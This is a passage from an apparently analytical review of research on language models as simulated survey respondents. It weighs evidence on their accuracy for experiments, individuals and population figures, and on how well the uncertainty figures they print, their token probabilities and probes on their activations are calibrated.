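- **Forward continuity:** the answer follows naturally from the prompt in form, tone and content.
- **Pattern correspondence:** the answers show the same relationships between ideas, demographics and behaviour as human data.

They call these criteria a minimum and ask for repeated support across data sources, measures and groups, without setting a pass mark. The first three mostly concern whether the text is convincing, and a model could meet them while getting every percentage wrong, so only the fourth is much use to the charity.

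Suppose that half of a town's adults own their home and half support a cut in property tax. The cut is supported by 80% of owners and 20% of renters, but a model predicts 50% support in both groups. The model's overall rates of homeownership and support are exactly right, and they could also be right within every age group and for both sexes. But a politician who used the model to learn what homeowners think would underestimate their support by 30 points.

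*Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026) measures these kinds of success separately. Marginal fidelity measures how well the simulated distribution of each answer matches the human one, and association fidelity does the same for the correlations between answers. Transfer fidelity measures whether a trait predicts an outcome with the same slope in simulated people as in real ones. To pass, the simulated slope must be statistically compatible with the human slope and also clearly different from zero in the same direction. Without the second condition, a simulation could pass by being so noisy that its slope was compatible with anything. *Beyond the Mean*, a 2026 ICML paper on simulated surveys, reports that such relationships tend to be too weak in simulated data.

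### Predicting the results of experiments

The best-known successes involve experiments, where researchers want to know the difference between two groups' average responses rather than the averages themselves. In the 2024 working paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. They used GPT-4 to simulate how such samples would respond to each version of the experimental material, then subtracted one simulated average from the other to predict the effect. Across 476 effects, the predicted and real effects had a correlation of 0.85, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. The version published in *Nature* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants.

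A correlation of 0.85 means that the model was good at distinguishing large effects from small ones. The predicted sizes could still be wrong, because predictions exactly twice the real effects would have a correlation of 1. A researcher who planned a study with those doubled predictions would recruit a quarter of the people needed.

Other early results were more mixed. Yeykelis and colleagues, cited by Madden, used Claude 3.5 to simulate over 19,000 participants and rerun tests of 133 published effects. They reproduced about 76% of the main effects but only 27% of the interactions, where the size of one effect depends on another variable. Madden treats the gap as a sign that models become unreliable on more complex patterns. That may be true, but a rerun with people would probably also reproduce a smaller share of the interactions than of the main effects. The statistician Andrew Gelman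 has pointed out that detecting an interaction half as large as a main effect takes 16 times as many participants, so the original interaction findings may have been flukes more often than the main effects. Separating the two explanations would require human replications of the same 133 effects.

Madden also cites Chen and colleagues' study of 319 field experiments, in which models did well overall but failed systematically where gender, culture or identity was involved.

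Developers can also train a model for the task. Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, is a version of Llama fine-tuned on more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. It predicted the choices of people it had not been trained on and did well on some altered and new tasks. Its creators wrote that it could predict behaviour in any experiment that can be put into words, but other researchers objected. Madden makes the narrower claim that Centaur predicts well in the kinds of experiment it was trained and tested on, which seems to me to fit the evidence.

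The clearest recent failure outside surveys is in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026), which tested models on field trials of two COVID-19 vaccination campaigns, in rural Ghana and in Sweden. Models not trained on data from the trials misjudged vaccination rates by up to 75 percentage points, and their predicted effects varied erratically in size and even direction. Fine-tuning on pilot data brought the predicted rates within sampling error of the real ones, but the predicted effects followed whatever differences the pilot happened to contain and were no more accurate than forecasts made without a model.

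A model can predict the average in each group accurately and still get the difference between the groups wrong when that difference is small. Suppose the real vaccination rates are 70% without the campaign and 73% with it, and a model predicts 72% and 71%. Each prediction is off by only two points, but the model predicts that the campaign lowers the rate by one point when it actually raises it by three.

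### When memorised results matter

A model's training data may describe the experiment whose result it is asked to predict. Madden argues that this overlap matters for claims about generalisation, subgroups, causes or posterior beliefs, but less for narrow predictions in familiar domains, provided that researchers disclose the overlap and the model passes tests on data outside it.

For the charity's purpose, memorisation is an advantage. If the model has memorised Tennessee's homeownership rate from a recent census table, its estimate will be good. But the memorised rate doesn't help with a subgroup that the table leaves out, and it could make the estimate worse if the rate has changed since.

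If a model remembers published results, its accuracy on them will overstate its accuracy on new experiments. Suppose a model remembers the direction of 60 out of 100 published effects and guesses the other 40 by coin toss. It will get about 80 right, but on new experiments it will get only about half right. The *Nature* study partly addresses this problem because many of its experiments were published after GPT-4's training data ended. Gao and colleagues took a similar precaution by using a survey wave released in October 2024, 18 months after their model's training cutoff. The model couldn't have copied those respondents' answers, but it could still use the general knowledge that older and richer people are more likely to own homes, which is what a predictor should do.

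Fine-tuning makes the problem worse, since it can teach a model the answers to particular questions. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) examined a model fine-tuned by other researchers on 170 social science studies. The model explained 7.57% of the variation in individuals' answers around the average in those studies, but 0.73% in 40 studies left out of the training. A model without this fine-tuning explained 1.50% and 1.77%, respectively. Nearly all of the apparent improvement was specific to studies the model had already seen.

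### Averages and individuals

Some researchers use a model to stand in for a particular person. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed about 1,000 people for two hours each, gave a model the transcripts, and had it answer the General Social Survey as each of them. The model matched participants' answers 85% as well as the participants matched their own answers when asked again two weeks later. Its accuracy also differed less between political, racial and gender groups than when prompts gave only demographics. Madden recommends building simulated people from this kind of individual data, partly because researchers can then test each simulation by asking the same person.

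Much of the 85% could come from predicting common answers. If 90% of people give the same answer to a question, a model can match 90% of individuals without any information about them. Ahn and colleagues tried to remove this advantage, using four datasets with more than 400,000 participants. They subtracted the average human answer to each question from both the real answers and the predictions, then measured how well the remaining differences matched. The score is the squared correlation, so 0% means that the predictions explain none of the differences between people.

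In the first version of the paper, the models explained 3.05% of these differences in the main dataset, against a human benchmark of 53.6%. The current version takes the predictions that each original study used for its main analysis, and reports between 1.8% and 10.8% across the four datasets, with a benchmark of 61.2%. The benchmark is the share of the differences that stays stable over about four weeks, and so the most that any predictor could explain. It is often described as how well people's earlier answers predict their later ones, but a person's earlier answer is noisy and explains only the square of 0.612, or about 37%, which is still far more than the models explain.

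In all four datasets, predicting the average answer for everybody was more accurate than using the models' predictions. In the table, a score of 100 means exact agreement with every human answer. Scoring differs between datasets, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Dataset | Language model | Average answer for everybody |
|---|---|---|
| 18 recent studies of one group of participants | 75.8 | 76.9 |
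| Survey of the same group | 72.7 | 75.6 |
| US election studies | 75.3 | 76.6 |
| 40 studies left out of fine-tuning | 71.4 | 73.3 |

This comparison puts the models at a slight disadvantage, because the average human answer is known only after running the survey. But it shows that high accuracy isn't evidence that a model can distinguish between individuals. In the second dataset, the average answer alone reached 92.6% of the accuracy of people's own repeated answers. Park's 85% isn't directly comparable, because it comes from a different survey with different scoring, but interpreting it also requires an average-answer baseline.

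The personas had some predictive value. When Ahn and colleagues randomly reassigned each prediction to a different person, the score fell from 3.05% to at most 0.03%. But people's differences are mostly specific to the question. In the survey dataset, only 6.4% of the variation came from a general tendency to answer high or low, while 54.8% came from stable reactions to particular questions. A persona may record that a woman is 60, religious and careful with money but reveal little about her views on nuclear power. The model recovered about a tenth of this question-specific variation.

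None of this would matter to the charity, because it wants an average, and as Ahn and colleagues say, estimating a population mean doesn't require reconstructing every person. The models' averages were decent but not precise. In the main dataset, they correlated at 0.78 with the human averages across questions, and in a related analysis they were off by a mean of 8.6 points on a scale from 0 to 100. For comparison, when a population is evenly split on a yes/no question, the share of yes answers in a random sample of 20 people is off by about nine points on average. Where no survey exists, an estimate of that quality can help in planning one. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) also concludes that simulated respondents are most useful for designing surveys.

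### Equivalent sample size

Gao and colleagues express a model's predictive value as a number of people. The equivalent sample size is the smallest number of human observations that an ordinary algorithm needs in order to predict as well as the language model:

N* = min { N : e(N) ≤ e(LLM) }

Here e(LLM) is the language model's average error and e(N) is the algorithm's average error after training on N people. To estimate e(100), for example, the researchers split the survey into blocks of 100 respondents, trained the algorithm on each block, tested it on everyone else, and averaged the errors. They increased N until they could no longer conclude with 95% confidence that the language model was better, so the resulting values of N are lower bounds.

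One study compared GPT-4 with two standard methods, a random forest (which averages many decision trees) and a regression with a penalty for complexity. All three received the same facts about each person, including age, job, education, religion and health.

| Outcome | GPT-4's error | At least this many people (random forest) | At least this many people (regression) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns or rents | 24% wrong | 590 | 676 |
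| Drinks alcohol | 40% wrong | 41 | 59 |
| Hourly wage | $12.50 (root mean square) | 17 | 20 |
| Smokes | 23% wrong | 1 | 1 |

The first and last rows have nearly the same error rate but very different values because smoking is much less common than owning a home. Suppose 13% of the respondents smoke. An algorithm that sees one person's answer and predicts it for everybody will be wrong 2 × 0.13 × 0.87 = 23% of the time. GPT-4's 23% error rate would be no better than that, and worse than the 13% from answering "no" for everybody. If 60% own their home, the one-person method is wrong 48% of the time, so an error rate of 24% is much better.

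The measure is useful because it compares the language model with a competing algorithm, which an error rate alone does not do. But the result depends on the prompt, the model and the competing algorithm, and a weak competitor makes the language model look more valuable. The researchers also define a version for predicted treatment effects but give no estimates of it.

The figure of 590 describes the model's guesses about individuals, so it doesn't mean the charity can skip a survey of 590 people. If 24% of the guesses are wrong, the estimated share of owners could be exactly right, because the mistakes in each direction cancel out, or 24 points too high, because every mistake turns a renter into an owner. A random survey of 590 people would be within about four points of the true share. Renda and colleagues' estimate that models' priors are worth about five real observations doesn't contradict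 the figure of 590, because their estimate measures knowledge of population quantities.

### Can a model be an optimal estimator?

Yang (2026) takes the most optimistic position, arguing in *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* that a well-calibrated model can estimate an average response as well as any method could, at far lower cost. The claim covers only conditional means, such as the average answer in each arm of an experiment, and not individuals, distributions or reasons. The poor results for individuals therefore don't refute it.

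The argument starts from an identity. If the responses Y under some condition have mean μ and variance v, then the expected squared error of a prediction f is

E[(Y − f)²] = v + (μ − f)²

No prediction can reduce the variance v, which comes from differences between people. The best prediction is the mean μ, because any other adds its squared distance from μ to the expected error. Yang proves that, as training data grow, a model's expected error approaches v plus the square of a fixed bias, which is the error that remains because the model can't represent the truth exactly. If the bias is zero, the expected error approaches v, the lowest possible.

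A model can have nearly optimal risk and still be well off on the proportion that the charity wants. If 60% of people own their home, predicting 0.6 for each of them gives the optimal expected squared error, 0.24. Predicting 0.7 gives 0.25, which is only about 4% higher, but it overstates the homeownership rate by ten percentage points.

The larger problem is that Yang assumes the training data are a representative random sample from the target population and include every condition of interest. Web text isn't such a sample, and Yang accepts that representativeness is the condition "most likely to be violated in practice". In the earlier example, where a talkative minority wrote most of the posts about a policy, a perfect learner estimated support at 62% when it was actually 38%. In Yang's terms, that is a bias of 24 points, and more text of the same kind would not remove it.

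Several of the central proofs set the model's prediction equal to the average of the human answers in its training data. The result then follows from the law of large numbers, by which the average of a large random sample approaches the population mean. But these proofs assume that a language model behaves like such an average, which is what needed to be shown. Yang presents this step as an idealised special case. The argument also does not cover training on human ratings.

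A theorem about statistical power has a similar gap. In Yang's example, replacing 100 human answers with 1,000 simulated ones raises the chance of detecting a small effect from 52% to over 99.9%. But the test on the larger sample detects a difference in the model's answers, which may not exist in people's. If a change of wording affects the model's answers but wouldn't affect people's, more simulated answers will make the false effect look more certain.

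Yang supplements the theorems with a practical protocol that has much in common with Madden's rules. It requires at least 500 human answers paired with simulated ones, an estimate of the model's bias, and a final test of whether the simulated and human effects are close enough to count as equivalent. The researcher must stop if the bias is as large as the effect of interest.

The check on bias averages over conditions, so it can miss errors in the difference between conditions, which is what an experiment measures. If a model is five points too high in one arm and five points too low in the other, its average bias is zero, but its predicted effect is off by ten points. Yang advises plotting the bias for each condition, and the final test could also catch the problem, but both need a lot of human data.

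One of the worked examples shows how much. It concerns two ways of framing a political question, with average agreement of 0.72 and 0.78 and an assumed variance of 0.04. The human study would have 100 people per group. After calibration, Yang calls for 123 simulated answers per group and states that the equivalence test, with a margin of two points, passes with p below 0.01. By the paper's own formula, the standard error of the difference between the two effects is

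√(2 × 0.046/123 + 2 × 0.04/100) = 0.039

where 0.046 is the variance of the simulated answers. To pass even at the ordinary 5% level, the margin would have to be more than 1.645 standard errors, or 6.5 points. So a two-point margin can't succeed here, even if the simulated and human effects come out identical.

Simulating more answers would not solve the problem in this example, because much of the uncertainty comes from the people. Even with unlimited simulated answers and perfect agreement, the test would need about 540 people per group. The 500 human answers used for calibration already outnumber the 200 in the original study, and with 250 people per group they would be enough to estimate the framing effect directly to within about 3.5 points. Yang's method could save money in a much larger study, such as the paper's costed example with 2,000 participants, where the estimated saving is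 75%. That estimate counts only the 500 human answers used for calibration, so it holds only if those answers are also enough for the final test.

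## What a model's uncertainty figures measure

Human answers cost money, so users may want to rely on the model's own uncertainty instead. They can ask the model for a number, such as a standard deviation, or ask the same question many times and see how much the answers vary. Some users can also read the probability that the network gave to the tokens of its answer. Researchers can also try to decode the uncertainty from the network's activations.

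| Figure | Who can see it | What it directly describes |
|---|---|---|
| Printed number | Anyone with a chat window | What the model writes when asked about its uncertainty |
| Spread of repeated answers | Anyone willing to ask many times | The model's output for one prompt and temperature |
| Probability of the answer tokens | Users of some programming interfaces, and anyone who runs an open model | The same output, before sampling |
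| Decoded activations | Only people who can run the model themselves | Whatever the decoder learned to predict |

When a model answers without reasoning first, the frequencies of its repeated answers at temperature 1 match its token probabilities, apart from sampling error. The two can differ when the model reasons before answering. Suppose its reasoning leads to "yes" in 60% of conversations and to "no" in the rest, and it then gives its conclusion a probability of 0.99. The token probability in any one conversation would indicate near certainty, but the repeated answers would split about 60 to 40.

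The meaning of either figure also depends on the question. If the question is whether a particular adult smokes, a probability of 0.2 on "yes" expresses aleatoric uncertainty, and it is right when a fifth of such adults smoke. If the question is what share of adults smoke, a probability of 0.2 on "15%" is how often the model would give that answer. Only this second probability might reflect epistemic uncertainty about the share.

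### A standard deviation of 0.1

The clearest study of printed uncertainty is Gong and Castro Fernandez (2025), *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior*. They described 2,096 pairs of variables from real datasets to GPT-4o and asked it to predict each correlation, with a standard deviation to express its uncertainty. GPT-4o gave a standard deviation of 0.1 in 74% of cases.

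They then tried 50 pairs of variables named with random strings, such as "abc123". GPT-4o predicted a correlation of zero every time, and in 46 cases it again gave a standard deviation of 0.1. Someone who knows nothing about two variables should regard any correlation from −1 to 1 as possible, and if all are equally plausible, the standard deviation is 0.58. A standard deviation of 0.1 implies the correlation almost certainly lies between −0.2 and 0.2.

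Gong and Castro Fernandez think they know where the number comes from. Even when two variables are unrelated, their correlation in a sample of n observations varies by chance, with a standard deviation of

1 / √(n − 1)

which is 0.1 for 100 observations. When they asked GPT-4o what sample size it had assumed, it answered 100 in all 50 cases. On this account the model reported aleatoric uncertainty, meaning how much the correlation would vary between samples if the true value were known. The researchers wanted epistemic uncertainty instead. In their example, altitude and rainfall might have a correlation of 0.7 in the United States and 0.6 in Germany. A model that doesn't know which country the data come from should be unsure for that reason, however large the sample.

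The explanation fits the number, but part of the evidence for it is the model's own account, which could be an after-the-fact fabrication. Sampling error also shrinks as a correlation gets stronger, to about 0.05 with 100 observations and a true correlation of 0.7. The true correlations in this study were spread evenly from −1 to 1, so a model that calculated the sampling error would probably not give 0.1 three times out of four. The model may instead give 0.1 by default. Either way, the figure has little to do with the model's information about the two variables.

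The researchers also built distributions from token probabilities. They asked only for the correlation, listed the numbers that the most likely tokens could form, and placed a bell curve around each number, weighted by that number's probability. They set the width of the curves first by a standard statistical rule and then by tuning on 300 other correlations with known values. The table compares these distributions with the printed ones and with treating every correlation as equally likely.

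| Source of the distribution | Coverage of 95% intervals | Average log loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Printed estimate and standard deviation | 49% | 4.10 |
| Token probabilities, standard rule | 60% | 1.73 |
| Token probabilities, tuned | 89% | 0.27 |
| Every correlation equally likely | 92% | 0.69 |

The printed distributions had much worse log loss than a baseline that assumes no knowledge. The tuned distributions beat that baseline, but their good coverage came from tuning on the 300 known correlations, since the same token probabilities had only 60% coverage before tuning. The tuned distributions were also so wide that, even with all the token probability on zero, the 95% interval runs from about −0.75 to 0.75. GPT-4o got the sign right for 79% of the pairs, so its output was informative about the direction of a correlation but much less so about its size. Gong and Castro Fernandez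 advise tuning again whenever the model, the prompt or the task changes.

### Token probabilities for census answers

An earlier study found that the numbers models wrote in their answers were more trustworthy than their token probabilities. Cruz and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The models judged from descriptions of 160,000 people in the 2018 census survey whether each person earned over $50,000.

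The token probabilities ranked people by income well. Llama 3 70B gave a randomly chosen high earner a higher score than a randomly chosen low earner 86% of the time, both before and after tuning. A conventional algorithm trained on 1.5 million census records did so 90% of the time. But the scores were poorly calibrated, and tuning turned underconfidence into overconfidence. Base models gave nearly everyone a score close to 0.5, while tuned models often gave scores near 0 or 1. Llama 3 70B was underconfident by an average of 7 points before tuning and overconfident by 22 points after.

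The tuned models' scores stayed polarised even when the outcome was hard to predict. The researchers gave Mixtral 8x7B descriptions that started with two facts, place of birth and race, and added more two at a time. The tuned version was somewhat less confident with fewer facts, as it should be, but the standard deviation of its scores was always between 0.16 and 0.41, compared with 0.02 to 0.06 for the base version.

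A likely reason is that instruction tuning rewards the best single reply. If 60% of the people who fit a description earn over $50,000, "over $50,000" is the best guess for each of them. A model that always makes the best guess will give that answer a token probability near 1. This probability measures how likely the model is to give the answer and no longer reflects the 60% share.

Asking tuned models to print a probability mostly improved their calibration. For GPT-4o mini, the average gap between its probabilities and the actual frequencies fell from 24 points to 5, though it ranked people slightly less accurately. Calibration could still differ between groups. In the worst case, the tuned version of Mixtral 8x22B gave Black people scores that were on average 17 points lower than those it gave Asian people with the same real chance of a high income. These models are now old, so the figures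 are mainly of historical interest.

The two studies' findings are compatible because the printed numbers were different kinds of quantity. In the census study, the number was an estimate of how common high incomes are among people of a certain kind, and training text contains many such figures. In the correlation study, it was an error bar, for which the model would have had to assess how far off its own estimate might be. A model can therefore print a reasonable estimate with a useless standard deviation.

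### How much models know about population distributions

Even a perfect way of reading a model's probabilities would be of limited use if the model lacked accurate information about the population. Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) tested whether models have this information in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, using 169 tasks from ten US datasets on subjects such as health, drug use, household finances and crime.

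The questions take two forms. The first asks about a person, as in "Has a person aged 16 ever used marijuana?", and the token probabilities of the answers serve as estimates of population shares. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.01 and "no" 0.03, with the rest on irrelevant tokens, the estimated share who have used marijuana is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.03), or 25%. The second asks for the probability directly and offers a list of ranges to choose from. A score of 100 means the model's distribution can't be distinguished from the survey's, given sampling error, and a score of 0 means it is no better than an uninformed guess. The table shows the best average scores among openly available models.

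| Method | Groups defined by one characteristic | Groups defined by two to five |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of the answers | 22 | 17 |
| Asking for the probability | 41 | 33 |

Scores roughly doubled with direct questions, which agrees with the census results for tuned models. Two closed models from OpenAI, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, did better than the open ones on 63 of the harder tasks. But giving every subgroup the true rate for the whole population would have scored 46 on those tasks, and Plečko and colleagues note that if this baseline were set to zero, every model would score close to zero. They conclude that language models lack knowledge of real population distributions.

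That conclusion seems too strong, because the comparison uses the true population rate, which the models had to estimate. Suppose that 30% of one group and 10% of an equally large group smoke. Answering 20%, the true overall rate, for both groups scores 50. A model that answers 45% and 25% scores only 25 because both answers are 15 points too high, even though the difference between them is exactly right. A user with a reliable national figure could correct both answers. The scores do show that such a model's estimates need correcting before use.

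Fine-tuning the models on samples from the same datasets improved their scores only a little, although *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of simulated survey answers, cites studies in which fine-tuning on survey data brought predicted answers closer to those of human groups. GPT-4.1 had scored zero on 11 of the tasks, and access to web search did not raise its score on any of them. These tasks combine several characteristics, and published tables may not give figures for those combinations. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well score higher.

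The extraction method mattered in psychology too. *Bayesian Statistical Modeling with Predictors from LLMs* (Franke, 2024) compared several ways of turning model probabilities into predictions for an experiment on how people interpret language. Some methods fitted the average human choices in each condition and others didn't, and the models failed to capture how answers varied between individual test items. Researchers who report "the model's probabilities" therefore need to state how they obtained them.

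### Reading the spread from activations

In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) had Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023, continue series of numbers. They showed that the model's activations before it produces the first token of an answer already encode the spread of the answers it might give.

For each of about 66,000 artificial series, the model generated 100 possible next numbers. A probe, a small separate network, was then trained to predict the distribution of those samples using only the model's activations at the end of the prompt. One part of the probe predicts the order of magnitude and another predicts the value at that scale, because numbers in the thousands would otherwise dominate the training. The probe outputs quantiles, the values below which 2.5%, 25%, 50% and so on of the samples should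 fall, and pairs of quantiles form intervals.

The intervals were accurate on artificial series of different scales. The 95% intervals contained between 95.4% and 96.1% of the model's samples, and the 50% intervals contained between 48% and 53%. Results on real series, such as births and air passengers, depended on the probe's training data. When that data included other series from the same datasets, the 90% intervals contained 88.5% of the samples. They contained 82.1% for datasets not in its training, and 67.7% when the probe was trained only on artificial series.

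These percentages measure how many of the model's own answers fall within an interval, not how often the interval contains the true value, as coverage would. Suppose a probe predicts that 95% of a model's answers about the share of Germans who are conscientious will lie between 17.5% and 22.5%. If 95% of them do, the probe's prediction is correct, even if the real share is 35%. Checking whether the model's output distribution matches the world requires data about the world.

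Piskorz and colleagues checked the probe's single best predictions against the actual next numbers in artificial series. The probe was about as accurate as the average of 20 to 25 sampled answers, so it can save the computation needed for repeated sampling. But it has learned to imitate the model's answers and will reproduce their errors.

### Turning word probabilities into a posterior

Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, treats word probabilities as instrument readings that need a scale, just as the length of a thermometer's mercury column gives a temperature only after someone has marked the scale. Dixon takes the true scale to be a posterior from a separate statistical model of the evidence. This posterior doesn't depend on the prompt's wording.

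An invented clinical case shows the steps. A language model reads a patient's record and gives these probabilities to possible replies:

- "urgent review": 0.45
- "immediate escalation": 0.15
- "routine follow-up": 0.25
- "insufficient information": 0.10
- anything else: 0.05

The first two phrases mean the same thing for this purpose, so their probabilities add up to 0.60 for urgent. A reworded prompt might split that into 0.20 and 0.40, which would change the most likely phrase but not the total. The next step sets aside the 0.05 for other replies and rescales the rest, which raises urgent to 0.63. Finally, a calibration formula, fitted on other cases with known posteriors, converts the word probabilities into probabilities for the patient's condition. In the example it gives 0.51 for urgent, 0.48 for routine and 0.01 for insufficient information. Urgent and routine are therefore almost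 equally likely after calibration, although the 0.60 alone made the case for urgency look fairly clear.

Rescaling can magnify errors. Dixon proves that if the listed phrases cover at least a share m of the model's probability, and the errors in grouping and measuring them add up to e, then the total error after rescaling is at most 2e/m. With e = 0.03, the bound is 0.075 when the phrases cover 80% of the probability, but 0.30 when they cover only 20%. Covering enough of the probability can be difficult because the commercial service Dixon used returns only the most likely tokens at each step. A phrase missing from that output may still have some probability, but the amount is unknown.

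Dixon first tested whether word probabilities add anything to printed ones. The test used 200 short market commentaries, each with one correct reading out of four, such as "risk-on" or "unsure". The correct readings came from a manual check against fixed definitions. The word probabilities identified the correct reading in 88.5% of cases, compared with 81.5% for the printed probabilities, and had lower log loss.

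The main experiment used simulated cases whose exact posteriors were known. For each of two small OpenAI models, Dixon fitted the calibration formula on 240 cases and tested it on 100 new ones. Before calibration, the entropy of the word probabilities had almost exactly zero correlation with the entropy of the correct posterior, so it could not be used to tell how much uncertainty the evidence left. After calibration, the correlation was 0.74.

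The recovered posteriors were informative but rough. Their average error was about 0.04 in Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions. An estimate of 50% for something whose correct probability is 75% has about the same error. Dixon also used conformal recalibration to put error margins around the estimates, basing the size of the margins on past errors in cases with known answers. Margins designed to include the correct posterior 90% of the time did so in 94 of 100 test cases for one model and 90 for the other.

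Dixon measured every case five times, and variation between the repetitions accounted for less than 2% of the squared error, so more repetitions would hardly have improved the estimates. The settings left little room for random variation, but the result still shows that a model's answers can be consistent but wrong. For both models, at least one pair of cases with different correct posteriors produced practically the same word probabilities, so no calibration formula can separate those cases.

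In small tests, paraphrasing the prompt kept the estimate within a preset margin in 94% of trials for one model and all trials for the other. Putting the evidence before the definitions lowered these figures to 71% and 81%, respectively, although the information was the same. When Dixon replaced one piece of evidence with a contradictory one, the estimates almost always moved in the right direction.

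Known posteriors are hard to find for population questions. Dixon could calculate them because the simulation had a prior and a rule for generating evidence, but there is no agreed posterior for the share of Germans who are conscientious. A researcher could instead calibrate against survey results, which would test how often the model's figures match real outcomes but would not show that those figures are posteriors.

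### Can anyone interpret the uncertainty inside a model?

Madden argues that a language model has no explicit model of uncertainty about what it simulates. Experiments show that researchers can still extract information about uncertainty from a network, though this doesn't refute Madden's argument. Piskorz and colleagues used probes to estimate the spread of a model's numerical answers from its activations with good accuracy, and Dixon recovered rough posteriors from word probabilities.

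Madden is concerned with uncertainty about people, though, for which the evidence is much weaker. The probes recovered the spread of the model's own output for series of numbers, and Dixon's word probabilities became informative about uncertainty only after calibration against an outside standard. Most social scientists couldn't use the probes anyway, because they work with commercial models whose activations they can't see. They can see only printed numbers and repeated answers. GPT-4o's printed standard deviations barely changed with the question, and Madden cites experiments by Aher and colleagues in which repeated answers clustered much more tightly than those of real people.

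A more direct test would train a probe on a model's errors instead of its samples. Researchers could ask an open model thousands of population questions with known answers, record the error in each answer, and check whether the activations predict the size of the error on new questions. If they did, the network would contain usable information about how accurate its answers are. Researchers might still have to train a separate probe for each subject, given how much accuracy Piskorz and colleagues' probes lost on unfamiliar datasets.

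## Intervals that models state about populations

A user with only a chat window can still ask a model for an interval, and researchers can check such intervals by asking about populations that have already been measured. In most tests the intervals are too narrow, by an amount that depends on the model, the subject and how the question is asked.

### Four hundred questions about people

Hobor and colleagues took 100 questions from each of four datasets: a personality survey covering many countries, the US health survey NHANES, national health statistics from around the world, and job data from the website Glassdoor. They computed the answers from the data and looked for figures that nobody had published in that exact form, so that a model would have to estimate them rather than recall them. They tested nine models that reason before answering, at low, medium and high effort where the settings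 allowed it, and used two others as controls.

No combination of model and effort had coverage above 44%. Larger models did better. Claude Opus 4.5's 95% intervals contained the true value 42.6% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. These figures are less surprising given that half of Opus's estimates were off by more than about 23% of the true value. An interval of 17.5 to 22.5 around an estimate of 20 extends only 12.5% in either direction, so with errors like Opus's it would miss the true value more than half the time.

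The table shows how often some of the models failed to give a usable answer, and their median error as a percentage of the true value.

| Model | No usable answer, low → high effort | Median error, low → high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% → 2% | 24% → 23% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% → 0% | 16% → 21% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 89% → 0% | 6% → 24% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17% → 13% | 71% → 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25% → 25% | 90% → 91% |

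The fourfold rise in DeepSeek's measured error with more reasoning is misleading, because at low effort the model usually ran out of tokens before it reached an answer, and the 45 or so questions it did answer were probably easier than average. Gemini's figures are affected less by the same problem. GPT-5.2 clearly gained from moving to medium effort. Across all the reasoning models, more effort made the intervals wider without significantly improving their coverage, so the researchers are right to report no consistent benefit.

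The models did worst on health. On percentage questions from NHANES, their median answer was 18.0%, while the median of the true figures was 40.3%. Hobor and colleagues think that models default to low figures when they are unsure about health. Confusion between similar quantities could also contribute. One question asks what share of Americans have smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their lives, and a model that gives the share who smoke now will produce an answer that is far too low.

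The researchers also compared the models' estimates with a constant guess of 50%. The models were closer to the truth on 97.5% of the health questions with a true figure below 20%, but on only 57.8% of those with a true figure above 50%. Part of this difference arises because a guess of 50% is easier to beat when the true figure is far from 50%. Any estimate below 50% is closer than the constant guess if the true figure is 10%, but only estimates between 50% and 60% are closer if it is 55%. The models' high success rate on rare conditions is therefore weak evidence that they can estimate those figures accurately.

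In a smaller test, web search made four models' estimates worse overall. With search, they were closer to the truth on only 39.8% of the matched questions. The median error rose by 140% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 77% for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.2's fell from 5.5 to 2.6, but that comparison covered 32 questions and the change could be due to chance. Hobor and colleagues suggest that search interferes with what the better models have already learned. The choice of questions may also matter, since a search for an unpublished figure will tend to find one for a slightly different group or definition. Search would probably help more with questions that official tables answer directly.

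### Could vague questions or refusals explain the result?

The question about Germans who are "extremely high in Conscientiousness" does not define "extremely high". If scores follow a bell curve, about 16% of people are more than one standard deviation above the average, 7% are more than one and a half above, and 2% are more than two above. A model with perfect information about German personalities could still miss by using a different threshold from the researchers, so a miss doesn't reveal much about the model's information on Germans. A narrow interval is still overconfident, because a careful answer would allow for different thresholds with an interval from perhaps 2% to 16%.

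This kind of vagueness can't explain the overall result, because only a quarter of the 400 questions were about personality. Opus answered nearly all of them, and even if its intervals had missed the true value on every personality question, their coverage on the other three datasets would have been at most 57%.

Refusals can't explain the low coverage either. Many of the unusable answers were requests for clarification, which Hobor and colleagues regard as a reasonable response to low confidence. GPT-5.2 had coverage of 20.0% and failed to answer up to 17% of the questions. Even if every unanswered question counted as a success, its coverage would be only about a third. Models probably skip the harder questions, which would make the published coverage higher than it would have been on the full set.

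Asking for a "confidence interval" may have had a larger effect. A model could take the term to mean the sampling error of a survey, as GPT-4o perhaps did when it gave standard deviations of 0.1. It could then give a narrow interval even if it had learned little about the population.

### Asking for a whole distribution

Renda and colleagues left less room for that misunderstanding by asking for uncertainty about the population figure and telling the model to ignore variation between individuals. The model chose a type of distribution, such as a bell curve or a Beta, and set its parameters. The 178 statistics came from Glassdoor, NHANES and PitchBook, a database of company finance. Each statistic described a group defined by up to three randomly chosen conditions, for example the average weight of US adults who have diabetes, take medication for depression and have cholesterol above a certain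 level.

The resulting distributions were too narrow on the finance questions but tended to be too wide on the Glassdoor questions. If a bell curve is calibrated, 80% of true values lie within about 1.3 standard deviations of its centre. On the finance questions, it took about three standard deviations to include that many, even for the best models. The models also tended to overestimate in all three domains. Hobor and colleagues, whose data came partly from the same survey, found underestimates for health, so the direction of the error depends on the question.

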